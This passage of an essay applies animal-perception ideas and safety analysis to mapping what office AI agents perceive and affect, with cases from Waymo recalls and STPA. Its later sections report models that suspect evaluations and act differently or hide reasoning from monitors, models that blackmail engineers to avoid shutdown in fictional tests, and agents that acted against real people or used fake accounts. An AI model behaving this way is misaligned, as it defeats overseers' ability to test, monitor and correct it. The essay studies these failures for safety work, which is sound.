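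Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to a tool-using agent. Their example is a calendar agent that can list and change events and send emails. A user adds an appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the appointment is for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason for the change.

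The researchers begin with the people involved and what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user could lose privacy, and the other participants could fail to get news promptly. They derive two requirements from these losses. Emails must leave out private information unless the user has authorised it, and the agent must promptly tell all participants about any change.

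A language model might interpret such requirements loosely, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that separate software can enforce before each tool call. The software blocks some calls, requires others, allows others automatically and asks the user about the rest. It might block any email containing data the recipient shouldn't see, and require an email to every participant after each change. In the invoice office, it could block payments to unlisted accounts, require a check of the bank statement before every payment, allow small payments that meet all the conditions, and ask Maria about new suppliers. People stop reading approval requests when they receive too many, and this system sends far fewer than one that requires approval for every call.

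Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, in which a program searched all possible sequences of steps up to a certain length. The program quickly found a way for private data to leak into an email when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify everyone under those rules. The result depends on correct labels for every tool and piece of data, because software can't stop a private detail from leaking if somebody has labelled it public. The researchers had not yet built the software for real agents. They limit the proposal to agents with a narrow task, because a general-purpose agent can do so much that its developers can hardly say what it must not do.

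It is easier to find descriptions of how to do this kind of analysis than evidence that it prevents failures. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The result is encouraging for so little work, but that estimate was made in hindsight. A stronger test would compare incident counts between teams that did the analysis before launch and similar teams that didn't. The case for the invoice procedure as a whole rests on reasoning and on the track record of its parts.

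A firm might want a language model to draw up the map, to save a lot of work. But a model can miss an input or invent one, and its list may look complete either way. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this by applying STPA to the analysis tool. It treats the language model, the software that checks its output, the step that releases the results and the engineer on call as parts of a system that can fail.

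### Driverless cars and closed lanes

Makers of driverless cars have to declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive. California's definition includes the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all types of road, including freeways, at all speed limits and at any hour. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice on the road is widespread. It has no separate entry for lanes closed for construction, although Waymo can restrict its cars around "certain road features".

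In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it made some changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software in June and recalled 3,871 of its driving systems.

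Waymo's filing, published by the US road-safety regulator as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The filing doesn't show how much each contributed. The cause is clearer in an earlier recall for flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a fast road might detect a lane that could be too deeply flooded to cross and slow down without stopping, which means it perceived the danger but responded badly.

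Testers could use matched pairs to separate the two causes at a construction site. They would compare the car's behavior with a lane open and with it closed, first with no other hazard nearby and then with a hazard that the car could avoid by entering the closed lane. If the car stayed out of the closed lane only when there was no other hazard, the fault would lie in its priorities.

The June update addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three after a further software update on 6 November. *California bans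 Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, the day before that update, so the order of these last events is uncertain. Either way, Waymo had known for months which distinction its cars were missing and had not fully corrected the problem.

These cars are not language-model agents, but their domain statement has a weakness that a map of an office could share. It describes the world in human categories, such as "freeways" and "all times of day", and a closed lane on a freeway at night fits all of them. The statement doesn't show whether a car can tell that lane from an open one. Waymo says it carries out thorough validation before driverless cars enter a new area, but declaring a domain doesn't establish that the cars were tested on each distinction they must make within it.

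The statement also describes what happens outside the domain, where the car is designed to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping safely. It can do this only if it recognises that the conditions have changed, so it would not stop if it mistook a closed lane for an open one. The instruction "Hold any invoice that looks suspicious" would fail in the same way with an agent that judges invoices by their layout.

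On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. Besides the construction zone, it cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything, and temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the department evidence that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

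## How far does the comparison with animals hold, and can the map be finished?

The matched invoices in the payment office follow the pattern of von Frisch's coloured cards. But an AI agent differs from a bee in ways that could make the borrowed method misleading, and some of these differences also affect whether the map can be finished.

### Does anything matter to a machine?

Von Uexküll would have objected to the comparison, because for him an Umwelt belongs to a living subject, so a machine has none, however good its sensors are. He began his career explaining animals mechanically, as most of his colleagues did, and gave this up partly because of an experiment by the embryologist Hans Driesch. Driesch cut an early sea urchin embryo in half, and each half grew into a complete animal. Feiten explains that both men took this as proof that animals are not machines.

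Claus Emmeche, a Danish philosopher of biology, took up the question in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* (2001). According to Murdeshwar, who reread the paper for a lecture course at the University of Tartu, Emmeche wanted a theory that did not rely on hidden vital forces. He still doubted that robots have an Umwelt, because he thought that life depends on its material as well as its form, and that a robot would need the flexible self-organisation of living things. He reached no firm conclusion. Animals resemble us in build and share our ancestry, which gives us some basis for guessing at their experience, but we have no such basis with robots.

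A functional definition covers only what an agent can detect and do, so it applies whether or not the agent feels anything. Grey Walter's robot tortoises, small wheeled machines he described in 1951, steered towards light. They also seemed to be drawn to women's legs, possibly because nylon stockings reflected the light. Knowing what the sensors respond to is enough to explain this behaviour and to predict that a mirror might attract the tortoises too.

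Murdeshwar describes a much broader view than Emmeche's, held by the philosopher Tessa Leach. She counts everything that makes an impression on an object as part of its Umwelt, including the floor under a tortoise's wheels. In her sense, the tortoise experiences being lifted even if no sensor registers it. That is too broad for a map of perception, since an agent cannot respond to something that never changes its inputs. Her view is still a useful reminder that things an agent doesn't sense, such as a full disk, can disrupt it.

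The functional definition leaves out a difference between animals and agents. A biologist who knows what a tick needs can guess what it will respond to, but the owner's purpose is a poor guide to which facts an office agent will attend to. The agent's habits come from its training, and users seldom know what that training rewarded, so the tests matter even more for agents than they do in biology.

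The tick also suffers from her own mistakes, whereas an agent that deletes a budget harms the colleague who needs it. The agent has no reason to do better next time unless people give it one.

Uexküll also thought that animals perceive objects directly as things to act on, an idea that psychologists later developed under the name of affordances. A list of the distinctions an agent can make omits this kind of perception. It can show that an agent tells a locked file from an unlocked one, but not whether the agent treats the lock as a reason to stop or as an obstacle to get around. Two agents with the same inputs and tools also get the same list whether or not either has experiences, so the list is not a sound basis for deciding whether an agent deserves moral concern.

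### Senses that change overnight

A honeybee's colour receptors will have the same peak sensitivities next summer, so a biologist can measure them once and publish the result. An AI agent can change much faster, since an office can give it a new sense in an afternoon by connecting a calendar, and an update can replace the agent overnight. Animal senses also vary, though. Some insects use one opsin as larvae and another as adults, and individuals of the same species differ.

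Programs that an agent writes for itself complicate the map less than one might expect. Under Ay and Löhr's definition, anything the agent could discover with such a program is already part of its world. The firm can also map the account that these programs run under. If that account can't open the payroll, no script running under it should be able to. Somebody still has to test this, because agents have found ways around limits that looked secure on paper.

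There is no agreed rule for when to redo a map. The triggers below are an inference from the failures and experiments already described.

| What has changed | What may now be wrong | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the same tools | which differences the agent notices and uses | every matched pair |
| The harness | what reaches the model and what stays in the prompt | the list of inputs, and the pairs that depend on it |
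| A tool, password or permission | what the agent can affect | the new tool's effects, alone and combined with the old tools |
| Other software in the office | what happens after the agent acts | the effects of every tool connected to it |
| Nothing known, but the agent did something unexpected | possibly any part of the map | the record of that run, for an input or effect that nobody listed |

Replacing the model is a reason to repeat every test, even if the tools stay the same, because a list of inputs alone isn't enough to predict what the new model will do with them. In Enomoto and colleagues' experiment, the same page code helped strong models but made most of the weaker ones perform worse.

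Suppose the invoice office tests 12 distinctions and runs each version of a pair 20 times, for a total of 12 × 2 × 20 = 480 runs. A new model requires repeating all 480, while a change in the mailbox that affects three distinctions requires repeating 120. Software can repeat these runs overnight, whereas a biologist would have to train new bees. People still have to write the pairs and record which ones depend on which input.

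An incident is the most obvious trigger for revising the map, but by then someone may already have been harmed. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents in those tests acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests and their surroundings. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

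Anthropic's search for incidents shows that a map can still be wrong after its first correction. In July the company scanned about 141,000 records of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The list of those runs was incomplete, so the scan missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for traces of a connection, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million records flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It was better than the first because it looked for signs of access even where nobody expected any. An office could likewise search its agent's logs each week for addresses, files and recipients missing from the map.

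### When the subject suspects a test

Language models increasingly wonder what an experimenter hopes to find, which the bees in von Frisch's experiments did not do, though they may have been hungry or disturbed by a new arrangement of cards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes the institute's tests of models before release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

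A model may consider a possibility without believing it, and even believing it may not change how the model behaves. But the figure leaves testers with few cases to compare. If only 4 runs in 100 are free of suspicion, they need about 1,250 runs to collect 50 such cases, and those 50 may be unusual in other ways, perhaps shorter or easier.

Suppose an invoice agent always obeys the payment rules when it suspects a test, and breaks them half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but in only 10 per cent of its ordinary work, it will break the rules in 2 per cent of test runs and 45 per cent of its ordinary work. Repeating the test ten thousand times would measure the 2 per cent rate very precisely without revealing the rate in ordinary work.

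The 96 per cent does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this invoice agent, but there is some evidence that suspicion affects its choices. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high enough to indicate such a connection, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company offers hardly any estimate of how the choices changed. A suspicious model might be more careful because it thinks it is being watched, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

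Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity indicated that it believed it was in a test, although it never wrote this. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

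How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Tests can still expose missing inputs, because if the harness sends only the first page of an invoice, the agent can't see the second even if it suspects a test. An agent that tells a forged invoice from a genuine one has also shown that it can. But it may have opened the supplier list only because the task looked like a test, and it might not do so in ordinary work. A d′ from such a test is therefore better read as a measure of what the agent can achieve when it tries than as a forecast of what it will usually achieve.

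Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the incident in the UK tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

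One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a model is being tested. Making tests realistic enough may become harder as models get better at spotting inconsistencies.

Testers can also use a matched pair to check whether the agent distinguishes tests from real work. They would give it the same doubtful invoice in two settings, one obviously artificial and the other as lifelike as possible, and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did something similar when it added signs of a real system to Mythos 5's record, and the model's behaviour hardly changed. A lifelike setting may still arouse suspicion, so finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. The firm can get better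 evidence by checking a sample of the agent's real work.

### Too many situations to map

An agent that pays invoices has one job, but many people want an agent that can handle whatever task comes up. If 20 yes-or-no facts can affect such an agent's work, they combine into more than a million situations, and nobody will test them all. Testing the facts one at a time takes only 20 matched pairs, but it misses cases where two facts matter only together. Testing every combination of two facts would still miss any danger that requires three. On this view, developers would do better to give an agent good values, a cautious disposition and the habit of asking, and to rely on these in every situation.

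The best evidence for this approach comes from research on models from several companies that, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training such behaviour out of older Claude models. One was to train the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced its misbehaviour in the test to about zero, even though in the test the model faces the dilemma itself. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits.

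Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that about 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped. In one comparison, training on responses that included ethical deliberation cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 3 per cent, while the same responses without the deliberation cut it only to 15 per cent.

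*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers further support. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. That is a serious gap, because an agent gets much of its skill from this kind of training.

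Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey wrote less hopefully that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over and another did not, and they succeeded on older models and a small number of tests. Lindsey was describing what tends to happen across many attempts. Developers can evidently teach some general values, but they can't yet count on a lesson carrying over to the situation where an agent will need it, so they need to test whether it has.

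Mapping and training compete for time and money, but they solve different problems. A small firm can do only the mapping, because it rents a model that another company has already trained. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates controlling an AI's motivations from controlling the options open to it. His *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) concentrates on motivations that would hold even when an AI could successfully go rogue, and leaves techniques for restricting its options to later essays in the series. A map of what an agent can affect belongs mainly to the work on options, and it helps identify where a failure of motivation would do the most damage.

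Good values can't supply missing facts either. Even a considerate agent has to realise that it doesn't know something before it can ask, and it can't ask about everything. Somebody who knows what the agent can't see can tell it which questions are worth asking.

Values and caution matter most in situations the map doesn't cover. Suppose the firm asks its invoice agent to organise the summer party, a job nobody considered when drawing up the map. A cautious agent will check with Maria before it pays a deposit, but it may see no reason to check before it emails the invitations to an address called "everyone", which also includes all the customers. The firm could have found this problem by asking where the email tool's messages go, but not by imagining parties. The answer would have been just as useful for the invoices.
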